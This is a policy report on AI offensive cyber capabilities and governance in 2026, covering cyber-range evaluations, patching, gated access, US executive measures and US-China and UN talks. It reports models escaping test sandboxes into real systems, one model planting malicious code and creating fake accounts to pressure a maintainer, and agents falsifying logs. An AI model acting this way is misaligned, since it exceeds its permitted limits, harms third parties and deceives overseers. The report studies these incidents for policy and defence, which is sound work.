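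Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI then spent five months building a harder range, called Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The range simulates a company that does sensitive research. Its corporate, management and research systems are separate, administrators have a dedicated workstation, and software monitors the machines for attacks. Unlike earlier ranges, it has no planted route for the attacker to find. The models had network access but no login details, and were told only to gain control of the research systems.

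| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs, out of those completed | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | n/a | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | n/a | $429 | $168 |

OpenAI developed all three models. The two that succeeded did original security research during their attempts, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had not seen this behavior on its earlier ranges.

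Several conditions helped the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards against misuse. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms, one of Windows' built-in protections was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked recent updates. AISI also set up the network incorrectly, which let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI's description of this as starting "from a position of assumed compromise".

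The perfect scores are therefore weaker evidence about real targets than they seem. Twelve successes in twelve runs show that GPT-6.2 Astra could beat this network reliably, but every run had the same setup error and no defenders, so repetition could not show how the model would do elsewhere. A small network run entirely from a company's own premises is also unusual now that most organizations use cloud services. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization or evade a capable security team.

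Other conditions made the test harder than a real attack might be. The models worked alone, and AISI thinks a human guide, a larger budget or better supporting software could improve their results. The simulated company also had none of the forgotten old equipment that real ones accumulate, and Haigh noted that it may have been more secure than many live networks.

Results on real software were more mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, reports that the model solved 39% of the company's hard challenges on real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the hardest challenges, labeled "elite". AI attackers still fail at many things, but attempts are now very cheap. At $168 a run, a hundred attempts would cost $16,800.

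### Models that left their tests

Some of the year's most serious incidents happened while developers were trying to measure these abilities. In the July break-in at Hugging Face, the models that OpenAI was testing reached the production database behind Hugging Face's live service, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Agents being tested also reached a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test and entered other organizations' systems without permission, and Meta has disclosed an incident of its own.

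AISI also had an incident in July, while it was testing Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. The institute said that no harm resulted. When it later replayed the situation in a simulation, telling the model that its target was a real and unrelated person did not make an attack less likely.

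An explicit prohibition worked better in a later simulated test of GPT-6 Astra. Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, reports that the model strayed outside its task in 12% of runs, but in only 0.4% when its instructions expressly banned using the internet. At the lower rate, a developer that runs 10,000 such tests could still expect about 40 violations, so instructions are a poor replacement for a network barrier, though a useful addition to one.

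After the incidents, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called for strong safeguards and real-time oversight from the start, because detecting a problem afterwards would not be enough. Developers can act on this advice without new science. But a realistic test of an agent often needs realistic connections, so isolating the agent completely makes the results less informative.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

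Defenders were slow to repair known flaws long before AI could find new ones cheaply. In its 2024 annual study of data breaches, the US telecommunications company Verizon reported that organizations took about 55 days after patches became available to fix half of the flaws on a US government list of those known to be under attack. Researchers typically saw mass exploitation of such flaws within five days. In 2017, attackers stole data on about 147 million people from the credit bureau Equifax through a flaw for which a patch had been available for about two months.

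AI has greatly increased the number of known security flaws. By mid-November 2026, researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 that year, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. It also found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%.

If that percentage holds steady, attackers will have exploited about 1,400 of the year's first 100,000 flaws, roughly double the number for the year before. Most flaws can still wait, provided that defenders can tell which ones they need to fix right away.

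AI models have found software flaws faster than maintainers have fixed them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found in other people's software. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% of the total had a recorded fix. Some of the rest were probably recent reports or repairs that nobody had marked, so the ledger is a poor measure of the exact backlog. But much open-source software depends on volunteers, who don't have more time to check flaws when models find more of them.

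A patch also protects nobody until someone installs it. The NCSC's review of 2026 found that even state-linked hackers often got in through flaws that victims had left unpatched despite an available fix, according to techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them*. The NCSC saw AI used in real attacks, but none of that use had produced a new type of attack. In December Haigh advised organizations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. That is a very demanding standard for a hospital that has to test each update on its equipment before installing it.

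AI can also speed up defenders' work. Two British government pilot schemes used it to help find and fix more than 1,000 flaws in official systems. In another project, a model found, for less than £150, a serious mistake in a cloud system's settings. It had to combine five steps to show that an ordinary user could reach other users' data. AISI thought a routine review would probably have missed the problem.

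Mathematical proof could eventually remove some software flaws. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it found. A library is code that other programs reuse, so one proof can benefit many products. Earlier proofs of this kind were slow to produce. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years.

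Each of these proofs covers only the property that someone chose to state. A library proved safe from memory errors on inputs up to a certain size can still have another kind of flaw, and old copies of it stay in use until people replace them. The NCSC also favors software that rules out whole classes of flaw, because people patching flaws one by one cannot keep pace with machines that look for them. Proofs will probably help most in new software and widely shared components. They will do much less for the old equipment that Haigh advised organizations to take offline.

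### Gated access

Developers have tried to give defenders a head start through gated access, releasing a capable model, or some of its abilities, only to vetted users. In December 2025, OpenAI announced plans for such a system, which became Trusted Access for Cyber. ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* attributes the company's alarm to a rise in scores on a set of hacking exercises, from 27% for GPT-5 to 76% for a model released a few months later.

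Anthropic went further in April 2026 by withholding Mythos Preview from the public. Members of its early-access program, Project Glasswing, used the model to look for flaws in important software so they could repair them before similar models became common. The program started with about 50 organizations, and on 2 June Anthropic announced an expansion to about 200, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*.

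Companies can also offer one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, released to the public on 9 June, and Mythos 5, reserved for Glasswing partners, were the same underlying model with different safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach "Critical", the company's highest capability threshold for cyber risk, and OpenAI varies access to it according to how risky an account looks. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% is still a risk because a determined attacker can try many times.

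How long restricting access to a model delays misuse depends on how soon someone releases a similar model without restrictions. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes AISI tests on 70 cyber tasks in which the best models with downloadable weights matched closed models from four to five months earlier. In early 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The more recent gap was wider on the simulated networks, and AISI warned that its findings did not predict whether open models would match the latest jumps in capability as quickly.

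Organizations used to need 55 days to fix half of the most urgent flaws. A four-month head start is more than twice that, so it is long enough to be useful, but only for flaws that somebody finds and patches near the start. The 55-day figure also leaves out the other half of those flaws, and the organizations slowest to patch gain least from a head start given to others. Small hospitals and local utilities are less likely to be in a program of 200 organizations, though they benefit when a member repairs software they use. At the UN in July, France's delegate had raised concerns about the same divide between countries.

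### The directive of June 2026

The US government showed that month that it could cut off access to AI models by itself. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied both inside and outside the United States, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

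The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got around some of Fable 5's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities.

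On 26 June officials let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organizations. They lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and the public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often.

The directive seems to have prevented little harm. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the one demonstrated exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but government testers agreed that the company's safeguards were very strong, and the government published no technical case against them. The suspension also took Mythos 5 away from the Glasswing partners who were using it for defense, much as the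 2013 export controls on "intrusion software" had hindered people trying to report flaws.

The government's caution is easier to defend given what it knew on the first evening. It had evidence of a bypass in a three-day-old model that shared its core with one of the most capable hacking systems in existence, and no agreed way to judge how serious the bypass was. A short suspension can be sensible under those conditions. But the order had no published standard, stated grounds or fixed end, which made it harder to justify and meant other developers could not learn from it what to avoid.

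Anthropic has since been drafting a severity scale for such bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, though a shared scale would not settle who does the scoring. The scale would score how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would score very low on the first criterion.

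### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the directive, President Trump had signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an order that set up a voluntary process. The director of the NSA uses a classified test of cyber abilities to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, which officials and the developer choose together. The order states that none of this authorizes a licensing requirement.

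The order gave the government 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft. Thirty days is enough time to run an existing test but not to build a new one, given that Zero Energy took AISI five months. The order also set no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, warned that officials could use the process against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. That risk was plausible because the Defense Department had already labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company was suing to reverse the decision. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted extensive testing but wrote "I just don't like the idea of the government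 picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

The order's other main measure was a clearinghouse for software flaws, due within 30 days. The White House announced it on 14 July, twelve days late, under the name Gold Eagle. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) describes plans for companies and officials to avoid duplicating searches for flaws, confirm the ones they find and decide which to fix first. The software that went into use in August only checks incoming reports and removes duplicates before passing the rest to an existing federal system, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) considered the government's promises overblown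 but thought the program could help organizations set priorities. That help would be valuable if only about one flaw in seventy is ever exploited.

Officials finished the voluntary testing framework in early August, close to the deadline, but did not disclose its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. It was still unpublished on 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The test itself has to stay secret because developers could otherwise train models to look harmless on it. There is much less reason to hide the procedure, and outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has followed a framework they have not seen.

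The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators, lists further weaknesses in the order. Developers can decline to take part, the threshold could leave out important models, the review could be too short, and there is no new funding. Collecting sensitive details about many models in federal systems would also create an attractive target for spies.

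### The White House accord

The order dealt mainly with what people might do with a model after its release. By September, several developers had disclosed break-ins by their own models during testing. The next American text, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's preferred name for AI), also covered such break-ins. Trump signed it on 29 September with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose AI business is xAI.

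The accord describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, and make sure they do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways. A separate internal team should check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor should check it again, and an independent committee of the board should receive everyone's reports and ensure that problems are fixed. Trump called the accord morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, but it creates no legal duties.

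Officials and the companies set dates at a meeting on 3 December, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists them.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, including controls to stop models entering systems in unexpected ways |
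| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The first of these dates is only about three months after the signing, whereas the companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 had nine months to publish a safety framework. The order is a little odd, because an auditor hired in December will have no minimum standard to audit against until the end of January. There may also be six different audits. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord names no common auditor or testing method, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to work out standards. Without a shared method, a clean audit of one company cannot be compared with a clean audit of another.

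The accord improves on earlier promises mainly by adding an outside check. Few of the company safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored in 2025 described one, though some companies have since let outside evaluators work inside the company. Whether the accord adds much will depend on what auditors are allowed to see and publish.

The year's American and company measures compare as follows on the report's five dates.

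| | Gated access | Executive Order 14409 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem known | December 2025: OpenAI's warning | April 2026: Mythos Preview | July 2026: Hugging Face break-in |
| Text agreed | Each company writes its own rules | 2 June 2026 | 29 September 2026 |
| In force | Not applicable: voluntary | 2 June 2026, for agencies only | Not applicable: voluntary |
| Carried out | June 2026: about 200 organizations in Glasswing | August 2026: clearinghouse software in use, framework finished | Due December 2026 and January 2027 |
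| Effect measured | None | None | Too early |

Each text appeared two or three months after the event that prompted it, far faster than any earlier norm on computer security. The texts came out this quickly because they left out anything that required legislation.

### Voluntary rules, targeted duties or licences

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the accord as a move toward corporate self-policing. The argument for self-policing is that its rules can change as quickly as the models do, whereas a statute written around the tests of April 2026 would have been out of date by December. But four leading developers had already weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own. A voluntary accord gives nobody the power to object when that happens, and it does not cover developers that never sign.

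Licensing would close that gap, because no company could release a covered model without permission. It would also replace improvised orders like the June directive with a known procedure. Anthropic itself has argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. But a licensing office would need a test that separates dangerous models from safe ones, and AISI's best attempt at a durable test did not last the year. An office that is too cautious would delay tools that defenders need, while one that is too lenient would give false assurance by approving dangerous models.

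Requiring a licence to release a model would also not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during testing. To prevent that, the government would have to license development, which is far more intrusive.

Targeted duties, a short list of legal obligations aimed at particular hazards, are between the two. A developer might have to isolate dangerous tests from the internet, keep logs, report any unauthorized access within a fixed time and tell the victim. Lawmakers can write such rules without predicting how capable the next model will be. Regulators can check compliance afterward, because whether a test environment was isolated is a question of fact. The duties fall on the party that gave the agent its tools, which is important when no person had criminal intent to break in.

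Judging by 2026, this looks like the best of the three for unauthorized access by agents. Developers have already accepted the principle in the accord, so a law would mostly add a penalty and cover developers who did not sign. The accord acknowledges that its measures might eventually become law.

Targeted duties are less effective against people who deliberately misuse a model. Once a model is public, an incident report comes after the damage, and rules for isolating tests won't stop a criminal who has downloaded a copy. Some form of early government access still seems useful against such misuse, though governments could require developers to submit models for testing without gaining a veto over their release.

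The details of a reporting duty can also make it ineffective. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has promised to legislate "wherever necessary", and the government is considering how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research group, objected that the plans had no timetable and placed no obligation on AI developers. She noted that any reporting duty might fall only on the victims, such as operators of essential services. A hospital can report that someone broke into its network, but it often cannot know that the intruder was an AI agent escaping from a test in another country.

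## 2026: international talks on AI security

When an AI agent escapes from a test in one country and breaks into a network in another, the victim's government may have to learn the cause from the developer's government. The United States and China had no dedicated line for such warnings, and in September 2026 they agreed to create one. That month, leaders from 20 other countries called for international oversight of the most capable models, and Singapore raised the idea of a treaty.

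### From Beijing to Washington

American and Chinese officials had met to discuss AI once before, in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls it a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue after the US administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) calls it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without official AI talks.

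Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. The following week, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two countries would launch an intergovernmental dialogue (Global Times, *Chinese, US leaders agree to launch intergovernmental AI dialogue*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a "protocol" meant to keep AI models away from non-state actors (TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*).

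On 20 September, Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. The Business Times' *Bessent hails 'very successful' China talks on AI, trade* reported that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of national security incidents. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the AI discussion had not included export controls. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at China's Tsinghua University, had suggested in May that discussing chips separately might improve the atmosphere.

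Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September with different aims. Trump had posted beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that the Justice Department was America's guardrail, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026). Xi listed AI first among the subjects for the two countries and asked that it remain under human control. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026), reports that Xi also urged the two sides to use their strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other. This was probably a complaint about American limits on chips, among other things.

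Both governments had published the results of their talks by 26 September. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The next exchange was to take place by November, and the two countries would set up a communication channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese statement included both plans. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) noted that the Chinese statement was one page long and gave little detail.

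Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open its AI to China because the United States led by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Neither remark rules out an incident channel, since a government can warn another about an escaped agent without slowing its own developers or explaining how the model works. But the remarks suggest that American officials would share as little as possible.

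### What Shenzhen added

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced American chips. Bessent had said on 10 November that the meeting would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release.

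In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for the relationship as a whole, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The White House had not issued an account when CNA published *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Trump and Xi also joined Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, in declaring that a nuclear war must never be fought. The full text of the declaration, published by the Greek news site Newsbomb, does not mention AI.

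Much of the apparent progress therefore rests on what officials said.

| Subject | In a published statement | In officials' remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | Both governments, September | Bessent expected it to cover testing before release |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments, September | Bessent spoke of "national security" incidents in September and "serious" ones in November |
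| Calling the technology "super intelligence" | White House only | Chinese officials kept calling it AI |
| Keeping AI under human control | China's account of Shenzhen, as Xi's view | Bessent described a narrower agreement on military decisions |
| Human involvement in military decisions | None | Bessent, 20 November |
| Guardrails or regulation | None | Trump said he and Xi both favored them |

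Bessent presented the military agreement as one of the trip's main achievements, but VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, pointed out that no written statement included it. His wording also varied. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying first that people should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should begin without a person. A drone strike might be covered by the first description but not the second. Officers on both sides might follow an unwritten understanding, but people who weren't at the talks cannot tell what either president thinks he accepted.

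Trump's remarks on regulation are just as hard to interpret. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that he and Xi had agreed AI guardrails were good, and Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cited a Fox News report that both wanted regulations. But on the same trip he rejected global regulation. Most likely, he accepts some national rules and rejects international ones, though he has not described his position that way.

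### An incident on the new line

The two governments still have much to decide, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose that at 9 p.m. on a Friday in January, an AI agent escapes from a test at a company in San Francisco and enters the network of a hospital in Chengdu, where it is 1 p.m. on Saturday. It copies appointment records. Four hours later, while trying to free up computing power, it shuts down the system that schedules operations.

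Someone has to notice the attack, and China and the United States set very different deadlines for reporting it. If the hospital counts as critical infrastructure, it has one hour to report a major incident to Chinese authorities. The American company might have 15 days to report to the state of California, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk, and only if the incident meets the law's narrow definition. Chinese officials could know by 6 p.m. that an attack from an American data center had disrupted surgery, while nobody in Washington knew about it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents at home.

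It is also unclear what would trigger a call. Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an agent's unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country, in which case the call would be due at 1 p.m. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research group, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as the accidental shutdown of a hospital, in which case there would be nothing to report until 5 p.m. A low threshold gives the other side time to prevent damage but could produce so many calls that officials stop taking them seriously. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would also count as an incident.

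Neither government has publicly named an office that would make or answer the call if American officials learned of the escape and decided to warn Beijing. Triolo suggests assigning the role to technical staff at existing AI safety institutions or at new regulators. Bessent's department has led the American talks, but it does not test AI models. If the official who answers in Beijing is a diplomat, as in Geneva in 2024, the warning might have to pass through several offices before it reaches anyone who can help the hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders. That requires someone with the authority to contact them at any hour.

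The caller then has to decide what to share. Chinese engineers would want to know when the agent got in, which addresses it used, what it changed and how to remove it. Some of that could reveal how an American model finds and exploits flaws, at a time when Washington accuses Chinese companies of copying American models. In return, Chinese officials might have to describe the weaknesses of a hospital network to a government they suspect of spying on them. Triolo thinks whether the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

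Even full disclosure might not convince the other side. VOA cited a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents took part in July's Hugging Face break-in and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. If the Chengdu agent also falsified its logs, the company's records would be wrong, and American officials could pass on false information in good faith. A government that had ordered an attack could also use the channel to claim it was an accident. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, considered a hotline a step in the right direction but said it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

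Nothing published describes what should happen after the call. American officials could order the company to stop the agent, if they have the legal power, and the company could send engineers to help. Chinese officials could wait for an explanation, cut connections to the data center or retaliate. The September statements don't commit either side to waiting. The two governments also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, so officials might not know which line to use if an agent entered a defense network.

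The case becomes harder if the agent runs on a Chinese model that someone in a third country has downloaded and set up. Beijing would then have no developer it could order to shut the agent down, and it might know less than the victim. Brookings lists how to treat open models among the questions the dialogue still has to settle.

These gaps are normal for an agreement only a few months old, and the channel can still be useful. It should work best for accidents, because the developer's government has information that the victim lacks and a strong interest in sharing it quickly. It will help less with deliberate attacks. A Chinese expert quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina warned that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for an attack by the other, and proposed joint or parallel exercises based on invented incidents. An exercise would cost little and would force each side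 to name the people who answer on its end of the channel.

American specialists have low expectations. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the September results might already be close to the most the two countries could agree on. Chan said an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could at least publish who answers the line and what counts as an incident.

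### The UN's panel and first Dialogue

An incident channel between two countries does not cover other countries. The US–China arrangement, for example, would not have helped Australia when an escaped AI agent got into its Medicare statistics portal.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies open to wider membership. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess evidence but do not prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments and others. Neither deals with military uses of AI. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

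The panel published its preliminary report days before the first Dialogue, which met in Geneva in July. In it, the panel warned that sound rules for AI depend on evidence that may arrive only after the chance to use it has passed (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). This problem resembles Collingridge's dilemma. The panel's advantage over national advisers is that governments without their own testing institutes can use its findings, which neither Washington nor Beijing controls.

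The panel followed in September with a shorter brief on loss of control, which warned that safeguards were falling behind. The brief came out about two months after the Hugging Face break-in it examined, much faster than most UN work. The panel could move quickly partly because it needed agreement among 40 experts instead of 193 governments.

Governments found agreement much harder. At a summit in Geneva the same week as the Dialogue, the General Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, called consensus among all UN members "almost impossible". Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the ITU, said binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the current political climate. He expected national rules and company policies to spread across borders instead.

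After the Dialogue, the UN launched another body, the AI for Good Global Commission, with more than 40 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE. It aims to widen access to AI and build trust, but it cannot make rules. The US and Chinese governments are not on it. Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics objected that it also excludes civil society groups, which are often the first to hear from people harmed by AI. The UN modeled the AI commission on one founded in 2010 to spread broadband. Fifteen years later, a quarter of the world's people were still offline, though the earlier commission never had the power or money to connect them.

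The General Assembly has scheduled a meeting for 15 December, and the next Dialogue is due in May 2027. Anja Kaspersen of the IEEE said reaching a treaty before then would be "difficult".

### Twenty countries and a call for control

The leaders of Finland and Norway sought support from a smaller group of countries. On 21 September, during the General Assembly's annual meeting in New York, they launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The President of Finland published it with a list of 22 signatories. Two of them are Finnish and one is the president of the European Commission, so the list covers 20 countries. These include European states such as Germany, Spain and the Netherlands, as well as Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

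Reports disagree about whether France signed the call. The official list of 21 September does not include France, the United States, China or Britain, and Hindustan Times (2026) noted the same four absences. The call was still open to other leaders, so France could have signed later.

The signatories made three requests:

- **Companies** should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks.
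- **Governments and regional organizations** should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- **UN members** should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold, a defined level of ability that triggers extra duties.

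Some coverage overstated the call. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* described it as a call for binding international oversight. In the official text, the signatories ask states only to "explore" an institution. They also call for mandatory testing, but they address that request to companies, which cannot make a test compulsory for their competitors. The leaders who signed could make testing compulsory in their own countries, but the call does not commit them to doing so.

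The request for shared incident reports is the easiest to carry out. The signatories could agree among themselves on a form and a deadline, then let others join. Australia would then have had somewhere to report the break-in at its health portal. But most of the companies whose agents might escape are American or Chinese, so the group would often receive reports from victims but not from developers.

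The request about thresholds is harder to meet. OpenAI itself decided that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level. The call does not address whether a company's own threshold would be enough for the institution the leaders want to summon governments, or whether the institution would need its own test and the access to run it.

The call is nowhere near a tipping point by Finnemore and Sikkink's rules of thumb. The twenty countries that signed it are about a tenth of the UN's members, and the two states whose support matters most did not sign. The call is still a more useful signal than February's New Delhi declaration, which far more countries signed, because it names specific measures that critics can later check.

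### Singapore's proposal

Singapore, which had signed the call, went further at the General Assembly on 26 September, when Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan said countries "must explore all options", including a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. Turkish President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan also called for a common legal framework in his speech to the Assembly.

Balakrishnan was worried about people losing control of autonomous systems, rogue actors using AI to make weapons of mass destruction, and economic and political upheaval. He thought it was too late to ask for a halt, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake for companies. He wanted testing before deployment, limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways for people to intervene when a system behaves unexpectedly. He suggested that a new institution might set technical standards, as the ITU does, and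 verify conduct, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology.

He was more cautious with reporters afterwards. CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* quoted him as saying that "at least the discussions have begun", though he thought it too early to conclude that a convention was necessary. Singapore has therefore put forward an idea for discussion, without a draft text or a date for negotiations.

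In the meantime, Balakrishnan proposed that governments that disagree about policy cooperate on science, by developing comparable tests and agreeing on ways to report serious incidents quickly across borders. He also favored flexible coalitions that let willing countries go ahead and others join later, citing Pacific trade agreements as examples. This is slightly at odds with his argument that the UN should play the central role because every country belongs to it. A coalition could agree on a reporting form in months, while a UN text would take much longer but give more countries a say in writing it.

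### Objections from Washington, Beijing and elsewhere

The United States objects to the whole idea of international control of AI. In Shenzhen, Trump said the country opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow rules that destroyed the technology's potential, according to VOA. He also called AI "almost completely good" with "some bad elements" that needed watching. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), he feared that regulation would hamper innovation.

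There is a reasonable case for this. The strongest models are American, so an international institution would mostly restrain American companies. If China agreed to a rule and then broke it, the United States would be worse off. Bessent made a version of this argument after Shenzhen, saying that the lead of US laboratories was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. But that lead does not protect against accidents in American tests, which caused the best-known break-ins of 2026. The argument is also much weaker against sharing incident reports than against limiting development.

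China's stated position is nearly the opposite. On 28 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the UN should have the central role in governing AI and called the talks with Washington an "important pathway", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Xi asked in Shenzhen for closer coordination against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

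China's support for control has limits too. Its foreign ministry dismissed calls by American technology leaders to slow AI development as "fear-mongering". China did not sign the call for control, although that text asks for the kind of work through the UN that Beijing says it wants. Chinese leaders may be wary of verification, or may prefer a text they helped to write. A UN forum also suits China because it objects to American chip controls and can find many allies there.

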